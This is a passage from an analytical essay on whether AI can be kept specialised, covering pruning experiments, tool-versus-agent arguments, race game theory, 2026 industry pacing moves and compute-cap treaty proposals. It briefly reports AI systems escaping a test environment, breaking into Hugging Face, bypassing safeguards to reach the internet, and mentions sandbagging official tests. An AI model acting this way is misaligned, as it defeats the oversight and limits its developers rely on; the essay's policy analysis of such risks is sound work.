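This is because a wrong guess gives the network little help. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and a network that has found 15 of the right ones still does no better than chance, so its results don't show that it is close. A small task has only about 635,000 possible choices. Once a network has learned the four small tasks, it can combine the answers. For example, if two of the four groups contain an odd number of ones, the total is even. Networks with a second layer of processing, which can do the combining, learned faster and more often than networks with only one.

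Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to read a large library first. The "broad" training in the experiment was also fairly narrow, because every extra task was a component of the skill they wanted. The result therefore supports teaching the components of a skill first, such as arithmetic before algebra, but not teaching unrelated subjects. A developer who knew all the components of a skill could train a system on those and leave out everything else. For most professions, nobody has a list of all the components, and training on nearly everything saves the developer from having to write one.

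Michaud and colleagues then tried to shrink broad networks into narrow ones. In pruning, an engineer deletes the parts of a network that seem to matter least for the chosen task, then trains what remains a little longer to repair the damage. In distillation, the engineer trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's answers. The researchers compared the two methods on handwritten digits, keeping only the ability to recognise even numbers, and on a small general language model, keeping only the ability to predict Python code. In both tests, pruning reached a given level of performance with less data than distillation or training from scratch, although the researchers describe the finding for language models as tentative.

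It was much harder to establish that the unwanted skills had gone. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of puzzles and pruned them to keep one. They could often still recover part of the other, because the same neurons served both. When they retrained the network before pruning, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero, they could no longer recover the unwanted skill in the network they reported in detail. But they checked this only on the puzzles, and did not test whether the pruned language model had lost any of its skills outside Python.

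Another result suggests that pruning may not have removed the language model's other abilities. Deleting parts of the model at random, followed by some repair training, worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least useful for Python and then doing the same training. If Python and chemistry were stored in separate parts of the model, the targeted deletion should have worked better. A company that sold a pruned model as "coding only" would therefore need to test it for every ability it was supposed to have lost, including after a customer had trained it a little more.

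Pruning and distillation also need a general model to start from, so a society that used them would still depend on general AI. It would have to keep using the general models that already exist, or let a few laboratories build better ones under guard and release only narrow versions. The guarded models might be more dangerous than anything on the market.

### Why tools turn into agents

A system can also stop being a mere tool without learning a new subject, if somebody lets it act on its own answers. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users and designers will keep giving systems this freedom because they gain from it. He says it makes the systems both more useful and more intelligent.

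An agent is more useful than a tool because the person supervising a tool becomes the slowest part of the process as the tool gets faster. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to draft a delivery schedule and a manager takes another ten to check it. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, the job still takes just over ten minutes. Speeding up the program further would save at most six seconds unless the manager stops checking the schedule.

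The manager may also stop being much help. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. In the late 1990s the person's judgement improved the team's play. From around 2007, he writes, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People also usually want the result more than the advice. They use a map application to get somewhere, so a car that drives them there is better than directions.

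Gwern considers the gain in intelligence more important. An agent can choose what data to learn from, while a tool depends on what people give it. For example, a tool that predicts which chemicals will kill a certain bacterium learns from the compounds that chemists happened to test. If the system were an agent with a robotic laboratory, it could repeatedly pick and test the compound whose result would reduce its uncertainty most. Statisticians have long known that experiments designed this way can reach an answer with far fewer trials. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools: an agent can always choose only to answer questions, so it loses nothing by being able to act.

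However, he uses the word "action" very broadly. His list includes choosing which part of an image to concentrate on, how long to work on a question, and which examples to train on next. A system can do all of these without affecting anything outside the computer, and its users can still make every decision that matters to other people. The list shows that a good tool needs freedom over its own calculations. Only the examples that involve new experiments support letting it act in the world, and even then a chemist could run the tests it suggested, though more slowly.

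The trivial proof also leaves out the damage that mistakes do. Gwern assumes that an agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. Suppose instead that letting a system act saves a company $100 on each job, but one job in a thousand goes wrong and does $200,000 of damage. The damage averages $200 a job, twice the saving, so a company that has to pay for it should keep the person in charge. If its customers or neighbours pay instead, the company will remove the person and keep the $100. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

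*Tools want to become agents* makes a different argument. Suppose the owner of a planning tool asks it for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has, so the best plan may be one that the tool carries out itself. The owner could refuse, but would then have to choose a plan that looked worse.

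Events since then have mostly supported Gwern's view. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are deliberately making their models into agents because it makes business sense and customers ask for it. It also argues that training a model to solve harder problems makes it behave more like an agent whether or not its developers want that, and cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A single incident can't show a general tendency, and o1 could do this only because it was able to run commands. But developers give models such abilities because they make the models more useful.

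### The reply from the services model

Drexler would accept much of this. The services he described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) can include agents, such as a program that drives a lorry from one depot to another. He objects to the inference that because agents are useful, one general agent with lasting goals would be useful too. The lorry's owner benefits from a system that can steer and brake without asking, but gains nothing more if it also forms views on matters unrelated to driving.

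On this view, people can stay in control without approving every step. They can decide what a service is for, limit its time and budget, and inspect the result. The manager in the scheduling example could set rules for acceptable schedules once and then check a sample each week, which would remove most of the delay.

Drexler also separates learning from acting. A company with ten thousand self-driving cars can collect data from all of them, train a new version at its headquarters, test it, and send it out. The cars provide the experience that Gwern considers valuable, but no car changes itself on the road. Large language models are further evidence that the two can be separated, since they acquired most of their knowledge from existing text before taking any actions.

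Drexler's argument is a good answer to the claim that only a general agent can be highly capable, but a weaker answer to the worry that specialised systems won't stay specialised. A service stays bounded only as long as its owner keeps the limits, and each limit makes the service less useful in a way that somebody notices. The owner of the lorry might let the program choose its own route, then accept new deliveries, then negotiate the price, and each change would be a sensible improvement to a transport business. Drexler has since conceded that language models brought general agents closer than he had expected, and that people will probably build them even though he sees little need for them.

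### General ability from many limited parts

Even if every service kept to its limits, the whole collection might still become general. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in which a network of agents, each well short of AGI, could together do anything that people routinely do. They worry that most safety research assumes a single powerful system that its developer can test before release.

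They give the example of a financial report. One agent receives the request and divides up the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue and profit from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to look for trends. The first then combines the results into a summary that none of the four could have produced alone.

Tomašev and colleagues think the economics favour such arrangements. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper systems that are good enough, and somebody will build software to send each task to the right one. Standard protocols already let agents from different companies find and instruct one another. As these spread, connecting another specialist costs less. A better system for dividing up tasks could then suddenly make the whole network more capable, even if the specialists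 themselves stayed the same.

In that case nobody might notice when the network became general. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects, and for clusters that keep working together. They add that the network could include people. It might hire a person to inspect a building or sign for a parcel while it set the objectives itself, and they would still count that as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

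In the financial report example, limited agents combine into a larger skill, but one far short of general ability. The first agent has the hardest job because it has to work out what the client wants, divide the task sensibly and catch absurd figures. To do that for any request, it would need some knowledge of almost every subject. Tomašev and colleagues compare the network to a company that achieves what no single employee could, but a company's employees already have general intelligence. A hundred copies of MYCIN, each for a different branch of medicine, would not have detected that the cholera patient was dying of dehydration.

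Errors also build up along the chain. If a job passes through ten specialists and each does its part correctly 95 per cent of the time, the whole job comes out right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). If something in the network catches and repairs half the mistakes, that rises to about 78 per cent. But catching mistakes in every field again requires broad knowledge.

General ability in a patchwork therefore most likely comes from the system that assigns and checks the work. If so, someone who wanted to prevent it could aim a rule at that one system. Tomašev and colleagues think a network might manage without a central coordinator, with agents borrowing or buying skills directly from one another. They offer no large-scale example, but the hypothesis is worth watching, especially since many of today's "specialised" agents are general language models with narrow instructions and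 still have broad knowledge.

### A coding system that builds the rest

A single product, such as a system for writing software, can lose its specialisation in several of these ways at once. Suppose a country bans general-purpose AI and a company sells an excellent coding system there. The system writes, tests and repairs programs, and refuses to do anything else. Its purpose is as specialised as a chess engine's.

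An AI that specialises in writing software is hard to confine to knowledge of programming. To write a program that manages a hospital's waiting lists, it has to understand what "urgent" means, why a child may need a different clinic, and what happens when a patient dies before the appointment. Software for a tax office or a shipping company requires different knowledge. The better the AI gets at turning customers' requests into working software, the more it has to know about their work.

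Then the hospital asks for a program that predicts which patients will develop a dangerous infection. The coding system writes software that prepares the hospital's records, trains a neural network on them and measures its mistakes. The result is a narrow medical tool of the kind the ban was meant to encourage. A law firm orders a similar tool for contracts, and an energy company orders one to predict demand. After a few years, the coding system has built several thousand of these legal, specialised tools.

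For convenience, an engineer then has the coding system build a suitable tool whenever a customer's request does not match anything in the library. The system tests each new tool and adds it to the collection, so customers can now use one service for almost any problem. Ordinary improvements to a product that only writes code have produced Drexler's comprehensive set of services. If a customer then asks for a better coding system, the software can help with that too, because it can write the programs that train AI.

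The library of specialised systems would have gaps, because the coding system can write training software for any field but can't produce records that nobody has kept, and it has no quick way to find out whether a negotiation strategy or a school reform was wise. The library would therefore grow fastest where targets are clear and data plentiful, which is where specialised systems already do well. It might take much longer to cover work that depends on judgement, unless the coding system's own broad knowledge filled the gap.

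The company could restrict what the system does, for example by stopping it from running the code it writes or from starting large training runs. That would slow the process down, because a person would have to launch each run. But that person would not need to understand the code, and anyone in a hurry would have a reason to write a short program that launched the runs automatically.

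## Whether competition leaves anyone free to stop

A company that kept its coding system from running the programs it writes would risk losing customers to a rival that allowed it. Developers face the same problem at every step toward strong AI, and so do countries. Two rivals might both build strong AI even if each would prefer that nobody did.

### Two rivals and a disaster

Suppose that two rivals, which could be companies or countries, each choose between racing to build strong AI and stopping at specialised systems. If both stop, each gets a benefit worth 6. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first, so each gets 5 on average. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example.)

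If strong AI is perfectly safe, each rival does better by racing, whatever the other does. A rival that races gets 10 instead of 6 if the other stops, and 5 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both stopped, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a probability p that the result is a disaster that costs both sides 20 and leaves no other gains. Against a rival who stops, racing pays

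10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p.

This is more than 6 only while p is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent. If the rival races, the expected payoff from racing is 5(1 − p) − 20p = 5 − 25p. The expected payoff from stopping is −20p, because the disaster also harms the side that stopped. Racing is therefore better for every p below 1.

| Chance of disaster | What the rival does | Payoff from stopping | Payoff from racing |
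|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stops | 6 | 8.5 |
| 5% | Races | −1 | 3.75 |
| 20% | Stops | 6 | 4 |
| 20% | Races | −4 | 0 |

If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, the rivals are still in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, they are in a trust dilemma. Each does best by copying the other, so neither gains by racing alone or stopping alone. They can escape the dilemma if each is confident enough that the other will stop. When the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, a rival should stop if it thinks the other is more than 67 per cent likely to stop. When the chance is 50 per cent, that threshold falls to about 19 per cent.

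Each side decides whether to race based on how dangerous it believes strong AI to be. If one rival puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, the optimist will race whatever the other does. The pessimist, seeing this, does better to race too. A single confident builder can therefore start a race that everyone else would have avoided.

The quality of specialised AI also matters. If better specialised systems raised the value of stopping together from 6 to 8 for each side, building alone would be the better choice only if the risk were below about 7 per cent.

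The example is too simple because it gives a lone builder and two racers the same risk. Suppose instead that a lone builder would take its time and run a 10 per cent risk, while two racers would cut corners and run a 30 per cent risk. If one side raced, the other would do slightly better by staying out, which would be worth −2, than by racing, which would be worth −2.5. But each would still prefer to be the lone builder, which would be worth 7.

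### How a race wears away caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care teams would take when competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus s, builds the first AI. A weaker team can therefore overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

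A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of them chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or total safety if that figure is above 1. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 1/5, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. Their formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

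| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

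The surprising result is that a race is safest when teams know neither how capable they are nor how capable their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. AI companies publish benchmark scores for their main models, so they have a fair idea of how capable their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs, so hiding this information would have a drawback too.

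No team in their model can decline to build AI. Even a team that chooses total safety is still trying to build it, only with more care. So the model supports pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability while continuing to build, but it can't show whether teams would stop building.

### Whether superintelligence is worth racing for

Governments might fear losing a race more than companies do, because they could lose their independence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for an American race to superintelligence. It starts from two assumptions made by the race's supporters: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and care most about survival. The paper argues that if these assumptions are true, racing is a terrible idea.

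A race to build superintelligence could start a war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have good reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival finished building it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The builders could also lose control of the system, and a system able to defeat a superpower's army would threaten the country that built it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their own government, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

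Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Inspection could therefore be enough even if it were far from perfect. They also expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide because it would need huge data centres, though they concede that better training methods could change this.

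Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a leading advocate of the opposite view. Katzke and Futerman quote his prediction that superintelligence will bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". They say the view's supporters think a race is inevitable and that it may be dangerously naive to hope for cooperation, so a coalition of democracies should win the race.

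The military advantage that makes a race dangerous also makes cheating more tempting. If a country breaks an ordinary arms treaty, its rivals usually have time to rearm once they find out. If a lead of a few months in superintelligence were decisive, they might find out too late. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rational government would not want to cheat, because cheating would risk war and loss of control. But a government that trusted its engineers to keep control would value racing alone at much more than 2.

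They themselves give an example of a frightened government that builds anyway. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of ending in human extinction, and that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as extinction. The leaders will build it unless an agreement brings the chance that China does so below 10 per cent.

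The argument for a trust dilemma is weaker for strong AI than for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that a country might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case being first would not be decisive. They add that several superhuman narrow systems might bring similar economic benefits. This makes stopping at specialised systems less frightening for a country, because it could accept being second. But it also makes strong AI harder to ban, because building it looks less like a suicidal gamble and more like an ordinary investment.

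### What the companies did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about the most capable AI models. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later reported 1,324, including Amodei's and that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

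Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up the companies' view that they might soon need to slow down, but that none could risk doing so alone.

In January, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but he changed his position on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is that during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This alarmed Amodei, who feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

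He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
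- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 researchers could learn a lot from models, and he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument for slowing down therefore also supports continuing to build, since researchers need capable models to study.

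Other executives mostly agreed. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing the frontier, and Musk also supported the idea, according to the Chinese version of UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed in July that a standards body test frontier models across the industry (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Jensen Huang disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. He is the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which would sell the companies fewer chips if they did.

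This agreement does little to show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In both, each company would prefer everyone holding back to everyone racing, so each has a reason to call for common rules. The two dilemmas differ in what a company would do once it was sure its rivals had slowed down, and no company has been in that position.

Delays are better evidence than statements because companies give something up when they delay. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the first and most expensive stage of development, from November until at least January. He said the company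 wanted to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. However, it continued smaller research projects, which Amodei acknowledged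 would recover some of the lost time.

Some of Anthropic's rivals did not wait. Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models by late November. Anthropic had been moving quickly before its delay. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that, by one group's estimate, the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

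So a company can slow down for a few weeks while its rivals carry on, which contradicts the strictest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone. Investors did not immediately punish Anthropic, whose shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, though it also joined a major share index that day and a broker began recommending the stock. But a short delay barely affects a company's product, so this does not show that a company could survive giving up strong AI while its rivals kept going and its product fell much further behind theirs every year.

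None of the companies has proposed giving up strong AI. OpenAI has come closest, but its proposal covers only superintelligence. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. This would still allow strong AI, because the limit lies above human intelligence. UA.News reports that OpenAI would rather not build superintelligence than build it at the expense of human control.

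Competition authorities might also treat an agreement between companies to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The authorities would have some reason for suspicion. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would help the companies financially, since each more capable model costs far more than the one before.

A law avoids this problem and can also change the payoffs. In the example with a 5 per cent risk, the payoff from racing is higher than the payoff from stopping by 2.5 if the rival stops and by 4.75 if the rival races. An expected penalty of 5 for racing would make stopping the better choice in both cases, so neither company would need to trust the other. The American government has already restricted AI companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026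 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials examined what it could do. Both cases concerned access to finished models, but they show that the government can make these companies comply.

### Washington and Beijing

US President Donald Trump does not want to slow AI down. He told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. In September, he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits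 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A country that expects to win may not be in either kind of dilemma. In the example, both racers had an even chance of coming first. If one of them has an 80 per cent chance and the risk of disaster is 5 per cent, its expected value from racing is 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.6, which is more than the 6 it would get if both stopped. It would refuse an agreement to stop even if it were certain the other side would comply, so better inspections would not change its mind. A smaller lead or a greater fear of disaster could change it. With the same lead, the country would prefer that both stopped once it put the risk above about 7 per cent.

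China's leader, Xi Jinping, has spoken more warmly about cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control. In July he had said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He did not offer to slow down in either statement. Xi has also promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and offered to help developing countries build their own abilities. That would spread the benefits, but it would also increase the number of groups that could one day build strong AI. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the country ahead, so his statements alone do not show that China would accept limits on itself.

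The American and Chinese governments have at least started talking. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out their two statements, which are almost the same apart from the name they use for the technology. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

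Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement restricts how armies use AI but doesn't limit how capable anyone may make it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and says the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

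Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit that would fix their positions. McGuire still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other. If they came to see the danger as greater, they might face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which they would need that confidence more than anything else.

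The incident channel could build only a little of that confidence. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Even a well-run channel would carry only news of accidents, and a government could report every accident promptly while training the most capable model it could.

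## Whether a stopping line can be drawn, checked and kept

A government that wanted to stop at specialised systems would need a law defining which systems are too general for companies to build, and there is no accepted measure of generality. Aguirre, who wants such a law, concedes that no existing definition of AGI would get everyone to agree on whether AGI had arrived.

Suppose a legislature banned any system that works at a professional level in more than 50 of 100 listed occupations. A company could sell two systems that cover 40 each, or train its model to do badly on the official tests. A coding system that builds a new tool for every customer might count as covering only one occupation. Examiners could also test a model only after it was built, when its owner has already paid for it and wants to use it, and somebody may steal it.

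In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector can safely test for that ability, so their draft agreement presumes that anyone who trains a model above fixed limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

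### Counting operations instead

The limits in their draft apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations for each weight and each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of text needs about

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

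A developer can work out how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure. Large training runs also take thousands of expensive chips, which are much harder to hide than a program. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so a cap on compute also roughly limits capability.

Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. One weakness of using compute is that developers can make a model more capable after its main training by training it further on hard problems, connecting it to other software or giving it longer to work on each question. For example, a different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without extra training compute.

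A compute threshold can also cover narrow systems. ESM3, a specialised 2024 model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Most scientific tools are much smaller. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A cap would not affect tools like AlphaFold, but the law would need exceptions for the largest specialised models.

### What three proposals would stop

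Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, more than any model had used when he published his plan in March 2025. He would also cap running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He would limit speed because a fast enough system could do a great deal before anyone had time to intervene. Developers would have to report models that exceed 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in use.

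A company could cheat by training a huge model, using it to teach a small one and declaring only the small one's compute. Aguirre's accounting rules address this by counting all the compute that went into the huge model toward the small one's total.

His compute caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. He accepts that a cap is unlikely to prevent AGI unless it is set quite low, so he relies on licensing and liability to deter companies from building AGI. Whether his plan would stop strong AI therefore depends on how strictly regulators and courts would apply those rules.

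Scher and colleagues would set the cap a thousand times lower, at 10^24 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could train smaller models freely. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the cap. People could keep using these, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

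The MIRI draft is also aimed at superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. If governments had adopted the draft in 2025 and everyone had obeyed it, it would probably have stopped strong AI for as long as the limits held.

The draft concentrates on preventing new training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Once models can, inspectors also have to police how people use them, which is harder and more intrusive. By late 2026, preventing new training might not have been enough. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported in November 2026 that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

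Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It instead proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already reported in June that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

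The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days and exempts safety research.

In an invented example, the next model takes 180 days to build, and each model halves the time needed to build its successor. Ten generations would take just under a year. If such a rule made developers wait 90 days before starting each one, they would take about three and a half years. In practice the delay would be shorter, because older models could keep working during the wait. The rule would give people time to study each model, but developers could still build the tenth.

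| Proposal | Main limits | Effect on strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | No training above 10^27 FLOP; licences and strict liability for AGI below that | The cap alone would not stop it, but licensing and liability might |
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22; limits on research | Would stop it, if adopted early enough and obeyed |
| Amodei | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build better ones; tests and outside evaluators | Would slow it |

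In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. That is a fair request, because "infeasible" and "undesirable" are separate objections. If Amodei objects only that a pause is infeasible, better inspection could change his mind. But he also says that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely, and better inspection would not affect either reason.

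### What inspectors could see

The supply of AI chips passes through very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new chip and follow it to a data centre. The main gap is China, which is developing its own supply chain, so Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too.

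Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and either move it to a declared site or start monitoring it where it is. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and power use, and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

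The draft sets the threshold at 16 H100s because of how long illegal training would take. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Fifty hidden clusters of that size could reach 10^24 in about two weeks if they worked together perfectly. In practice they would take longer, because chips in different buildings exchange data slowly. The draft bans research into training across scattered sites in case someone solves that problem.

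Inspectors also have to know what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one. If inspectors allow only slow cables, the owner can still run models for customers but cannot easily train large ones. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

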